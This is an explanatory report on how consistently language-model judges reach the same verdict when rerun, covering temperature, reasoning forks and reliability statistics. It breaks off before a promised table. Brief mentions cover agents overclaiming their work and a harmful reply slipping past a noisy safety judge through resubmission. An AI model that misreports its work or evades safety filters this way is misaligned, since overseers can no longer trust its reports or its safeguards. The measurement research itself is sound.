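# How repeatable are language-model judgments? Sampling noise, confidence and majority votes

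## Why can the same model judge the same case differently twice?

A language model judge is a language model instructed to evaluate something, such as an essay, a computer program, another model's answer or a person's conduct, and return a verdict. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for this practice in 2023 (LLM stands for large language model). It spread largely because developers expected models to be cheaper and faster than human raters. But a language model normally produces its text by a random process, so the same judge can return opposite verdicts when given an identical case twice.

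### Judges and their verdicts

A language model acting as a judge might receive this case. A dying man asks his daughter how the family shop is doing. The shop went bankrupt a month ago, but she tells him that business is good. The model must decide whether what she did is acceptable.

The verdict can take one of three forms. A label puts the case into a category, here "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A pairwise preference picks the better of two options, such as telling the lie or changing the subject. A score places the act on a scale, such as from 1 (plainly wrong) to 10 (entirely fine). There can be more than two labels. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents overstate the work they have done, the judge sorts incomplete work into admission, omission and explicit overclaim. A score can also be a sum of labels. In *Three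 Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each short science answer against ten yes-or-no points and counted the yeses.

A judge looks more decisive when it must choose between two answers than when it scores each one separately. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared the two answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, but both models still picked winners in the direct comparisons. A judge that would give the lie and the change of subject about the same score will usually still pick one of them if the instructions require a choice.

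Repeatability matters most where nobody reads the verdicts one by one. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list training other models among the main uses of judges, with the judge's score serving as a reward or its comments as feedback. Random variation in the verdicts then affects what the trained model learns. Safety work also relies on judges. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used one to decide whether a model's reply amounted to blackmail, and a company can use one to decide whether a reply reaches the user. If the judge stops a harmful reply in only seven runs out of ten, anyone who can resubmit the reply may get it through by trying again. Some people would even take models' moral verdicts as a statement of what human beings value. One answer about the daughter would then represent the views of a great many people, although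 a second request might have produced the opposite answer.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, which is higher the better the token fits as a continuation of the text so far. The software around the model turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and appends it. Then the model computes a fresh set of logits for the longer text, and so on to the end. With z_i for the logit of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

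p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually choose. As Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, explain, a small T sharpens the distribution around the most probable tokens and a large T flattens it. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software simply takes the token with the highest logit every time, which is greedy decoding.

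Suppose the judge answers without reasoning, only two tokens have a real chance ("acceptable" and "unacceptable"), and the logit of "acceptable" is higher by 1. The formula for the probability of "acceptable" then simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−1/T)). This probability is 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5, and more than 0.999 at T = 0.1. The judge would therefore condemn the daughter in about 27 of 100 runs at T = 1, about 12 of 100 at T = 0.5, and about one in 22,000 at T = 0.1.

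The probability of each verdict depends on the gap between the two logits, divided by the temperature. With a gap of 5, the leading verdict has a probability of 0.993 at T = 1. With no gap, each verdict has a probability of 0.5 at any temperature above zero. The same temperature therefore produces mixed verdicts on close cases and hardly affects the others. The cases that are close for this model may not be the ones people find hard. Lowering the temperature makes the trailing verdict rarer, even in cases where it is right, and adds no knowledge about the daughter or her father.

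T = 1 is an ordinary setting for a judge. Zhu and Yagubyan both ran their judges at 1.0 because it is the default of the services they used. In a small test from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 prompt-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at T = 0, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures (a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true order), so in this test the temperature mostly added scatter around a stable centre. Scores still varied slightly at T = 0, and the variation can be larger elsewhere. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero returned the same verdict in all ten runs on only 40 of 50 comparisons. Yagubyan attributes this kind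 of variation to rounding and batching on the provider's servers.

Some researchers try to remove the randomness by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If everything else stays equal, the same seed produces the same draw. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, object that this only fixes one sample from the distribution, which may be misleading. They seem right, because a judge that returns "unacceptable" a hundred times with the same seed provides no more evidence than if it had run once.

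### Reasoning before the verdict

Unlike in the two-token example, many judges write out a chain of thought first, so the verdict comes after hundreds of sampled tokens, each of which becomes part of the text the model continues. One run might open with the father's peace in his last days, and another with his right to know what became of his life's work. Both openings are plausible and differ only modestly in probability, but each makes a different set of next sentences likely. By the time the model reaches the verdict, the reasoning it has already written may leave only one sensible choice.

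In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens at which a different choice changes the final answer. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then replaced each token of the answer with every alternative the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each one. In one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote a wrong name in its first step of reasoning. From that point, nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. Some forks occurred at seemingly minor tokens. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely result depended on whether the model opened a bracket. Forks were much more common in some tasks than in others. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 43% of the questions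 from a general knowledge exam and in none of the questions about tracking a coin through a series of flips.

GPT-3.5 is an old model that wrote short chains of reasoning by today's standards, but *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports something similar for two small models trained to reason at length. The experimenters restarted the reasoning 100 times from each sentence and measured the share of restarts that reached the correct answer. That share rose and fell sharply at particular sentences, mostly those that set a plan or addressed the model's uncertainty, and less at those that only carried out a calculation.

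These experiments used questions with known answers, but Macar and colleagues tested something closer to judging. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, whether a company should invite a job candidate to an interview, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight of the prompts, the model recommended an interview in 46.3% of runs on average, although the name and résumé stayed the same from run to run. If the model wrote a sentence calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, that made a "no" much more likely. Macar and colleagues chose the model and then the eight prompts because the answers varied, so the figure doesn't estimate how often model judges give different answers to the same case in general. It does show that a reasoning model can come close to an even split on a yes-or-no decision when the input never changes.

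### The verdict probability

It helps to have a single number for this. The verdict probability p of a case is the chance that one fresh run of the judge on that exact input returns a given verdict, taken over all the reasoning that the judge might write. In symbols, with r for a possible chain of thought,

p(verdict | case) = Σ_r P(r | case) × P(verdict | case, r)

Suppose the judge opens with the father's comfort in 60% of runs and with his right to the truth in the other 40%. If the first opening leads to "acceptable" 95% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the overall probability of "acceptable" is p = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. A single run doesn't show this number. The last factor in the formula, the probability of the verdict word given the reasoning written so far (the verdict-token probability), can be close to 1 both in runs that find the daughter's conduct acceptable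 and in runs that don't.

Each run is then a random draw that returns "acceptable" with probability p. Yagubyan similarly defines a trial of a judge as a random mapping from an input and its settings to an output. A judge that gives scores from 1 to 10 has a probability for each score instead of a single p. With two possible verdicts, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for p = 0.61 and about 10% for p = 0.95. Two runs can therefore differ unless p is exactly 0 or 1, and they differ about half the time when p is near one half.

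Changing the model, its prompt or its settings can change p. Temperature affects every token of a chain of thought, so no simple formula links T to p when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. Wu and colleagues found mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved at one temperature but never solved in 1,024 attempts at another. Some of these problems were solved only twice in 1,024 attempts, so chance may account for part of the difference.

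### Reliability and validity

A judge that returned "acceptable" for every case, whether the daughter's or a poisoner's, would be useless, even though its verdict probability would always be 1 and no two runs would ever differ.

Measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with what scores mean, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability concerns random error, and a reliable procedure gives similar results when it is repeated. The usual check is test-retest reliability, which measures how closely a judge agrees with itself when it gets the same cases again under the same conditions. Validity concerns systematic error. A judge's verdicts are valid to the extent that they are right by some outside standard, such as a verified answer or the labels of human raters. That standard can itself be weak. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers have collected human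 ratings of text with vague instructions and shifting definitions. The daughter's lie has no verified answer, so the only outside standard is what informed people think of it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge's verdict stays the same under edits that should not matter, and how often it changes under edits that change the right answer. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores a perfect 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Real judges lean the same way, at least on the study's task of spotting scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Seven judges kept their verdicts under 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed them under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

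Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found high repeatability combined with bias in judges that companies use. Their version of the constant judge always prefers whichever answer comes first. It would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias, meaning a preference for a place in the order regardless of content. Two of the 16 judges they checked for both, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly resembled it, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a marked position bias. Zhu's judge was lopsided in a different way. It accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer had not made and rejected only 0.1% of the points that it had. Simple noise around the right answer would not produce such one-sided errors.

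Reliability still matters for validity. If a judge's verdict on a case is as random as a coin toss, a single run has at most a 50% chance of being right. Norman and colleagues therefore call test-retest stability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

### What counts as a repeat

Rewording the instructions, swapping the order of the options or moving to another model can also change the verdict, even without sampling noise. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the more common verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. The two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 tasks.

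When a moral case is reworded, a change in verdict is especially hard to interpret. "She lies to her father" and "she reassures her father" describe the same scene, but a judge that treats them differently may be responding to something the words really add. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the right verdict should change. Repeating the identical input avoids this problem, because no difference in wording can explain a different verdict.

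Zhu notes that repeated runs of one prompt capture only sampling noise, because the wording stays fixed. A model could return the same judgment a thousand times under one set of instructions and the opposite judgment under a paraphrase of them.

Yagubyan presents the main experiment as repeated identical evaluations, but the order of the two answers changed at random from trial to trial, so the reversals reflect both sampling noise and position bias. Caching can hide sampling noise, because a server may send back a stored reply instead of generating a new one. Norman and colleagues switched it off for this reason. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports a strict test in which Claude Opus 4.8 received each of 774 requests eight times, with all eight copies identical down to the byte. It returned the same label all eight times for 705 requests (91.1%). Most of the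 disagreements on the other 69 were about whether an agent had claimed to have finished the work or had merely failed to mention the gap.

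## How is a judge's agreement with itself measured?

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with itself by running it several times on the same cases and comparing the verdicts. They can summarise the comparison with different statistics, and the same judge can look consistent on one but inconsistent on another.

The table below uses invented results. In each of ten runs, a judge labelled the same five acts acceptable or unacceptable. In three further runs, it scored those acts from 1 (plainly wrong) to 10 (entirely fine).

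| Case | Acceptable / unacceptable | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two runs disagree | Three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter tells her dying father that the bankrupt shop is doing well | 6 / 4 | 40% | 0.97 | 48% | 7, 3, 5 |
| A nurse breaks a promise to a colleague to report a drug error | 8 / 2 | 20% | 0.72 | 32% | 8, 7, 6 |
| A man keeps a wallet he found | 1 / 9 | 10% | 0.47 | 18% | 3, 2, 4 |
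| A shopper hands back extra change | 10 / 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 9, 10, 8 |
| An heir poisons his aunt | 0 / 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean | | 14% | 0.43 | 19.6% | |

### Measures for a single case

The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. Four of the ten runs on the daughter's case differed from the majority verdict, so its flip rate is 40%.

The flip rate takes no account of how the minority runs divide. Suppose the judge could also answer "can't say", and its ten verdicts on the daughter were six "acceptable", two "unacceptable" and two "can't say". The flip rate would still be 40%, although the verdicts are more scattered. Entropy picks up the difference. With p_v for the share of runs that return verdict v,

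H = −Σ_v p_v log₂ p_v

Entropy is zero when all runs agree and 1 bit when they divide evenly between two verdicts. It is 0.97 bits for the 6–4 split and 1.37 bits for the 6–2–2 split, but few people have a sense of what a value like 0.97 bits means in practice.

The chance that two runs disagree is easier to interpret. It is 2p(1 − p) for two possible verdicts and 1 − Σ_v p_v² for any number. None of these three measures reflects how serious a change is, so a move from "acceptable" to "can't say" counts as much as a full reversal. *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses "flip rate" for the chance that two runs disagree, while Yagubyan defines the term as this report does, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

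### The flip rate and the chance of a changed verdict

Yagubyan found a mean flip rate of 13.6% and concluded that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if repeated. That estimate is too low because the flip rate compares each run with the judge's most common verdict, while repeating an evaluation compares two runs, either of which may be unusual. If every case had this flip rate and only two outcomes were possible, two runs would disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5%, or nearly a quarter, of the time.

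Real cases differ in their flip rates, so two runs disagree less often than they would if every case had the same rate. With two outcomes, a case with flip rate f produces disagreement in 2f(1 − f) of pairs of runs. This is at least f, because f is never above one half. The curve 2f(1 − f) is concave, so for a given mean flip rate, disagreement is highest when every case has the same rate. A mean flip rate of 13.6% therefore corresponds to a disagreement rate between 13.6% and 23.5%. The lowest value occurs if the judge is equally likely to give either verdict on 27.2% of the cases and always gives the same verdict on each of the rest. In the table, the mean flip rate is 14% and two runs disagree 19.6% of the time.

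Yagubyan's results narrow the range slightly. The mean flip rate was 2.9% on the 14 steadier tasks and 23.6% on the other 15, so the chance of a changed verdict is at most just under 23%, even allowing for ties.

Allowing ties also raises the highest possible flip rate from 50% to 67%, because the most common outcome can have as few as a third of the runs instead of half. Yagubyan reports a flip rate of 56% for one reasoning task on which the judge could declare a tie. The most common outcome took 22 of the 50 runs, and the other two shared the remaining 28. Yagubyan describes the 56% as worse than an even split, but with three possible outcomes it is not worse than chance.

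Yagubyan also counts runs that depart from the majority verdict as incorrect. The majority verdict may itself be wrong, so these runs are unusual but not necessarily incorrect.

### Correcting for agreement by luck

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose a safety judge checks the same 100 replies twice. It clears 91 both times, flags one both times, and flags eight in only one run. The two runs agree on 92% of the replies, but only one of the nine replies that were ever flagged was flagged both times.

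Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, exposes this. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same case, and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if the same verdicts fell on the cases at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than luck. In the safety example, D_o is 0.08. Ten of the 200 verdicts are flags, so D_e = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and alpha is only 0.16. If half of all verdicts had been flags, the same 92% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.84. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, warn that when one of two labels makes up 95% of verdicts, luck alone produces 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance.

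For the five moral cases, D_o is 0.218. This is slightly more than the 19.6% in the table, because the formula 2p(1 − p), applied to observed shares, in effect also pairs each run with itself. Leaving out those pairs multiplies the result by 10/9. The 50 verdicts divide evenly between the two labels, so D_e is 0.5 and alpha is 0.56. (Krippendorff's own formula includes a small-sample correction, which makes it 0.57.)

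The calculation above treats every mismatch as equally bad. For scores, researchers can use the squared difference instead, so that a 1 and a 5 disagree more than a 1 and a 2. For ordered labels there is an ordinal distance, which Haldar and Hockenmaier used when a judge could prefer one model, prefer the other or declare a tie. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

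with p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by luck. It compares only two raters and gives each its own label frequencies. Alpha accepts any number of runs and copes with missing verdicts, which suits repeated runs of one judge better.

However, alpha depends heavily on the mix of cases. If the experimenter added 90 plainly harmful replies to the safety example and the judge flagged all of them both times, alpha would rise from 0.16 to 0.92, even though the judge would be no steadier on the original 100. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement, but such a threshold means little unless the label frequencies are reported too.

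### Scores and the intraclass correlation

For scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_noise)

The ICC can be estimated from the last column of the table. The five cases have average scores of 5, 7, 3, 9 and 1. The squared deviations of the scores from their own case's average add up to 14. Dividing by 10 (two free deviations for each of the five cases) gives a noise variance of 1.4. The squared deviations of the five averages from the overall mean of 5 add up to 40. Multiplying by 3, the number of scores per case, and dividing by 4 gives 30, which estimates the noise variance plus three times the case variance. The case variance is therefore (30 − 1.4) / 3 = 9.53, and the ICC is 9.53 / (9.53 + 1.4) = 0.87.

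Without the shopper and the poisoner, the ICC falls to 0.63, although no score has changed, because the remaining cases lie closer together and the judge was less consistent on them. Zhu shows a similar effect with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistent a checklist's yes-or-no items are with one another. In a simulation of a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu's real judge scored 0.5223, and verdicts with no errors scored 0.5231. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the cases beside any reliability coefficient, and criticises a study that took a value below 0.7 to mean that a model could not serve as a judge.

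The standard error of measurement is easier to use than the ICC because it is in points on the scale. It is the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by √(1 − ICC). In the table it is about 1.2 points, which is the typical distance between one score and the judge's long-run average for that case. Both measures pool the noise from all cases, so they don't show that the daughter's score ranged from 3 to 7 while the poisoner's never changed. Both also assume that the steps on the scale are equal. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, this is usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even steps.

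The ICC has several versions, and the choice between them can matter. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) distinguishes consistency from absolute agreement. If a second run scored every case exactly two points lower than the first, the consistency version would be 1, while the absolute version would fall. Absolute agreement seems the better choice for repeated runs, since a user normally sees only one run and can't tell whether it was a harsh one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistency ICC of 0.977 for three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. It also reports that 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs, which is easier to interpret. The paper argues that this result partly compensates for weak agreement between its two judges (an alpha of 0.627), but it doesn't, because one judge's stability doesn't show which of the two is right.

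### Variance components and averaged runs

The analysis of scores can be more detailed. Each score is then a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + case effect + run effect + residual

The variances of the last three are the variance components. The run effect is a shift that all the scores in one run share. If every verdict comes from a separate call to the model, nothing connects the third score for the daughter with the third score for the wallet, so the run variance should be close to zero. The estimate from the table is exactly zero, because the averages of the three runs (5.6, 4.6 and 4.8) differ no more than expected from noise. A real run effect could appear if the provider changed the model between runs, or if the judge scored all the cases in one conversation. The residual contains everything else, including sampling noise.

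Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, uses these components to predict how dependable an average of k runs would be:

φ(k) = σ²_case / (σ²_case + (σ²_run + σ²_residual) / k)

Strictly speaking, this is what *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, calls the index of dependability. The relative generalizability coefficient leaves out σ²_run, because a shift common to all cases doesn't alter their ranking. If the run variance is zero, the two coincide and reduce to the Spearman–Brown formula, with ρ for the ICC of a single run:

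φ(k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

GPT-4o-mini, one of Yagubyan's two judges, had an ICC of 0.575. The formula predicts an ICC of 0.73 for the average of two runs, 0.84 for four, 0.90 for seven and 0.93 for ten, so most of the gain comes from the first few runs.

A φ(k) of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the verdicts are right. Zhu makes this point about a related index for pass-or-fail decisions, which was only 0.54 to 0.68 for verdicts with no errors. More runs also can't average away an error that the judge makes every time. Zhu explains that one judge under one prompt has no variance component of its own. If the judge is always too lenient towards nurses, that leniency is counted in the case effect and looks like a real difference between cases.

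Several judges have to score the same cases before this kind of error shows up. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, gives a formula that covers both models and repeated runs. Adapted to m judges with k runs each, the error variance in the ranking of cases is

σ²_case×judge / m + σ²_residual / (mk)

where the first component measures how differently the judges treat particular cases. Suppose the case variance is 3, the case-by-judge variance 1 and the residual 2. Ten runs of one judge give a coefficient of 3 / (3 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.71, and no number of further runs could bring it above 0.75. Two runs each from five judges cost the same ten calls and give 3 / (3 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.88.

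An experimenter must run each judge more than once on each case to estimate the two error components separately. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a judge's peculiar reaction to a case can't be distinguished from random noise if the judge gives only one verdict on it. Pooling judges can also mix the two components. Yagubyan pools both judges' scores and attributes 44.7% of the variance to random noise, but the judges' own ICCs imply only 42.5% for one and 22.6% for the other. The pooled figure probably includes differences between the two judges or between the two answers they scored.

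### McDonald's omega

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used a different coefficient, McDonald's omega, on 100 runs per question. It treats each run as an imperfect indicator of one underlying "true" judgment. With λ_i for the strength of the link between run i and that judgment, and θ_i for the variance of the run's error,

ω = (Σ λ_i)² / ((Σ λ_i)² + Σ θ_i)

This form assumes that the errors are independent of the true judgment and of one another, and that all runs measure the same thing. Separate calls to a model should satisfy the second assumption. The "true" judgment is only the judge's own central tendency, so omega does not measure whether that judgment is correct.

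Omega is useful for tests whose questions differ in how well they reflect an ability. Repeated runs of one judge are interchangeable, so their λ values should all be equal, and omega then reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula for the sum of all the runs. By that formula, an omega of 0.70 for 100 runs would imply a reliability of about 0.02 for a single run, which seems implausibly low. The format of the verdicts may explain this. The judges chose among answers labelled A to E, and these letters have no numerical order. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also shuffled the answers separately for each question, so "A" on one question was unrelated to "A" on the next. An alpha with nominal distance would suit such verdicts better, provided that each letter is first replaced with the identity of the model that wrote the answer.

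### Errors in the design of repeat studies

Changing the order of the answers between repeats, as Yagubyan did, mixes position bias into the measurement of sampling noise. With a random order, a judge that always prefers the first answer would change its winner about half the time. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends random order because position bias then cancels out in the average, but this helps only in reaching a fair verdict, not in measuring sampling noise. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty kept the order fixed across all repeats of a question. *Pinned and Still Unstable* measured disagreement between repeated runs separately for each order, and for one judge found nearly identical rates (2.86% and 2.89%).

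Cached replies and fixed random seeds cause the opposite error. The experimenter may count one draw several times, which makes the judge appear perfectly stable. Comparing the full text of the replies is a simple check, because two long chains of reasoning sampled at temperature 1 are unlikely to match word for word by chance.

Measuring agreement also requires a rule for replies with no readable verdict. In one pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the software could not read a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, so the main study used a stricter output format. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty put all such replies into one extra category, so two failures counted as agreement. They acknowledge that this inflates their reliability figures.

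Too few repeats make individual cases look steadier than they are. If the judge returns the same verdict 90% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.73, five with probability 0.59 and ten with probability 0.35. The flip rate is also too low on average in small samples, because the experimenter estimates the most common verdict from the same few runs. For a case on which the judge is equally likely to return either of two verdicts, the expected flip rate is 25% with three runs, 38% with ten and 44% with fifty. The share of disagreeing pairs doesn't have this bias, as long as no run is paired with itself.

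The number of runs needed depends on the question. Haldar and Hockenmaier used three, and found no significant change in alpha when they tried up to ten. One of their benchmarks alone has more than 5,000 cases, so the errors on individual cases largely average out. But three runs are far too few to tell which of those cases are unstable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five for published leaderboards.

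Averaging over cases can also hide the noise in individual verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini evaluate 200 cases per task ten times. It reports 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores that are only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are useful for comparing systems, but they give little idea of how stable the individual verdicts are. A judge that tossed a coin between 0 and 1 on each of 200 cases would produce a mean between 0.43 and 0.57 in about 95% of runs.

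A mean flip rate has a similar weakness. Yagubyan's two judges had mean flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% but medians of only 4% and 6%, because a minority of tasks caused most of the instability. *Pinned and Still Unstable* therefore reports both the share of cases on which the judge's verdict ever changes and the rate of disagreement on those cases. That share grows with the number of runs. A case with a true flip rate of 5% has a 40% chance of showing at least one flip in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty.

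## How often do verdicts change when the judge is sampled again?

Two runs of the same judge on the same case disagreed 1% of the time in one study and more than a quarter of the time in another. Both studies used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which human raters have marked which of two chatbots did better. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) found the lower rate with one judge, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found the higher rate with another.

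### Labels and preferences

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each case three times at a temperature of 0.6. Their judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and R1 Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Both Qwen models reason at length before they answer.

In the SummaC task, the judge labels a news summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for R1 Distill and 0.79 for Qwen3. With two labels, the disagreement expected by chance is at most 50%, so two runs disagreed on at most 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries, respectively.

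The same judges were less repeatable on MT-Bench, where they could prefer either chatbot or declare a tie. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for R1 Distill and 0.56 for Qwen3. Qwen3 returned the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the 761 conversations. In each of the others, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so the chance that two runs disagreed was between 26% and 39% across all 761 conversations. Human raters had an alpha of 0.48 with one another on these conversations, only slightly lower than Qwen3's alpha across its own runs.

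Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the judge's labels on SummaC with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of consistent summaries that the judge labels correctly and the percentage of inconsistent summaries that it labels correctly.

| Judge | Single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
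| R1 Distill | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Up to a third of Llama's labels changed between runs. Its accuracy varied by only about two points because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled out changes from wrong to right.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning sampling off makes a judge less accurate has weak support if the alternative is a single sampled run. Turning it off lowered accuracy by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, none of them larger than the standard deviation between runs. The majority vote was 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 points more accurate than a single run, so the table is better evidence for running a judge three times than for sampling itself.

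Yagubyan used far fewer cases but ran each one 50 times. A minority of the 29 tasks accounted for most of the 13.6% mean flip rate. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks.

These figures probably overstate how unstable the same judges are in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. The judges gave one set of answers an average of 9.3 out of 10 and the other 9.4. The figures may also be a poor guide to other judges, since both judges tested are small models from OpenAI.

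Yagubyan then asked how many runs it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, which is roughly 100% minus the mean flip rate. Three runs raised the match to about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. If every task had a flip rate of 13.6% and two possible outcomes, three runs would have reached about 95%. The extra runs were needed because the judge was close to evenly split on some tasks.

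Yagubyan separates 14 "easy" tasks from 15 "hard" ones and finds that three runs reach 95% on the easy tasks, while the hard ones need more than 50. However, the tasks were divided at a flip rate of 10%, so the hard tasks flip more by definition. The labels also suggest that something about the tasks made them hard, which this split can't show. The target is also uncertain on tasks where the judge is almost evenly divided, because a second set of 50 runs could easily have a different majority.

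The answers were shown in random order, so position bias could have added to the flip rates. It is hard to say by how much, partly because Yagubyan uses the letter A in two ways. GPT-4o-mini preferred A on 21 of the 29 tasks, and Yagubyan treats this as a bias towards the answer shown first. But in describing the study's limitations, Yagubyan says that GPT-4o-mini wrote answer A and the larger GPT-4o wrote answer B.

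If A meant the first answer shown, a judge that always preferred the same text would return A in about half of the trials and so have a flip rate near 50%. The low flip rates on most tasks would then mean that the judges chose almost entirely by position. It seems more likely that A was a particular answer. In that case, the 21 out of 29 could mean that a judge preferred its own writing or that those answers were better, and it is not evidence of position bias.

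### Scores

Scores can change without affecting a decision, but the changes can also be large. Yagubyan estimates that one judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. This gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points for a single score and 1.7 points for the difference between two. The average gaps between the paired answers were far smaller, so scoring each answer once could not have separated them. The 0.6 may be slightly too high because the pooled analysis that produced it mixed some real differences with the noise.

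*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested judges on answers from a company chatbot that looked up internal documents before replying. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each scored every answer ten times for relevance, accuracy and completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness scores varied most. This is plausible, since a judge can check relevance from the question and answer alone, but to check completeness it must also work out what the answer might have left out.

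Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the other judges. At temperature 1, it gave most answers a perfect accuracy score in nearly every run, but its scores on a few questions moved between 0 and 1. An average over all questions would make this judge look consistent. But a company that used its score to decide whether to forward a customer's question would sometimes get opposite decisions on the same question.

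Lau's instructions may have contributed to these jumps, because they required the judge to give zero on all three criteria if the answer amounted to "I don't know" or "I cannot answer this question". Some answers are borderline. In one case, the chatbot explained why it could not supply a diagram, and Gemini gave it full marks for completeness while GPT-4o gave it half. Under a strict reading of the rule, both should have given it zero. A judge that applied the rule in one run and not in the next would change its score by the full length of the scale, even if its assessment of the answer had barely changed.

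Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their judges score summaries from 1 to 5. Measured by alpha, R1 Distill and Qwen3 were fairly repeatable on coherence and factual consistency but very unrepeatable on fluency. The fluency result may be partly due to the statistic, because if nearly all the summaries are fluent and receive the same high score, a few changed scores are enough to produce a low alpha.

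### Temperature

Li and colleagues varied the temperature while keeping the judge and its instructions the same. They ran 350 cases from MT-Bench and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, ten times at each of six temperatures. The two main judges were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B, neither of which reasons at length by default.

In the three formats, the judge compared two answers directly, compared them with the help of a reference answer, or scored each one separately from 1 to 10, with the higher score winning. In each format, the judge either returned only a verdict or wrote a brief explanation first. The table shows how often two successive runs disagreed on the MT-Bench cases at temperatures of 0.01, 1 and 3.

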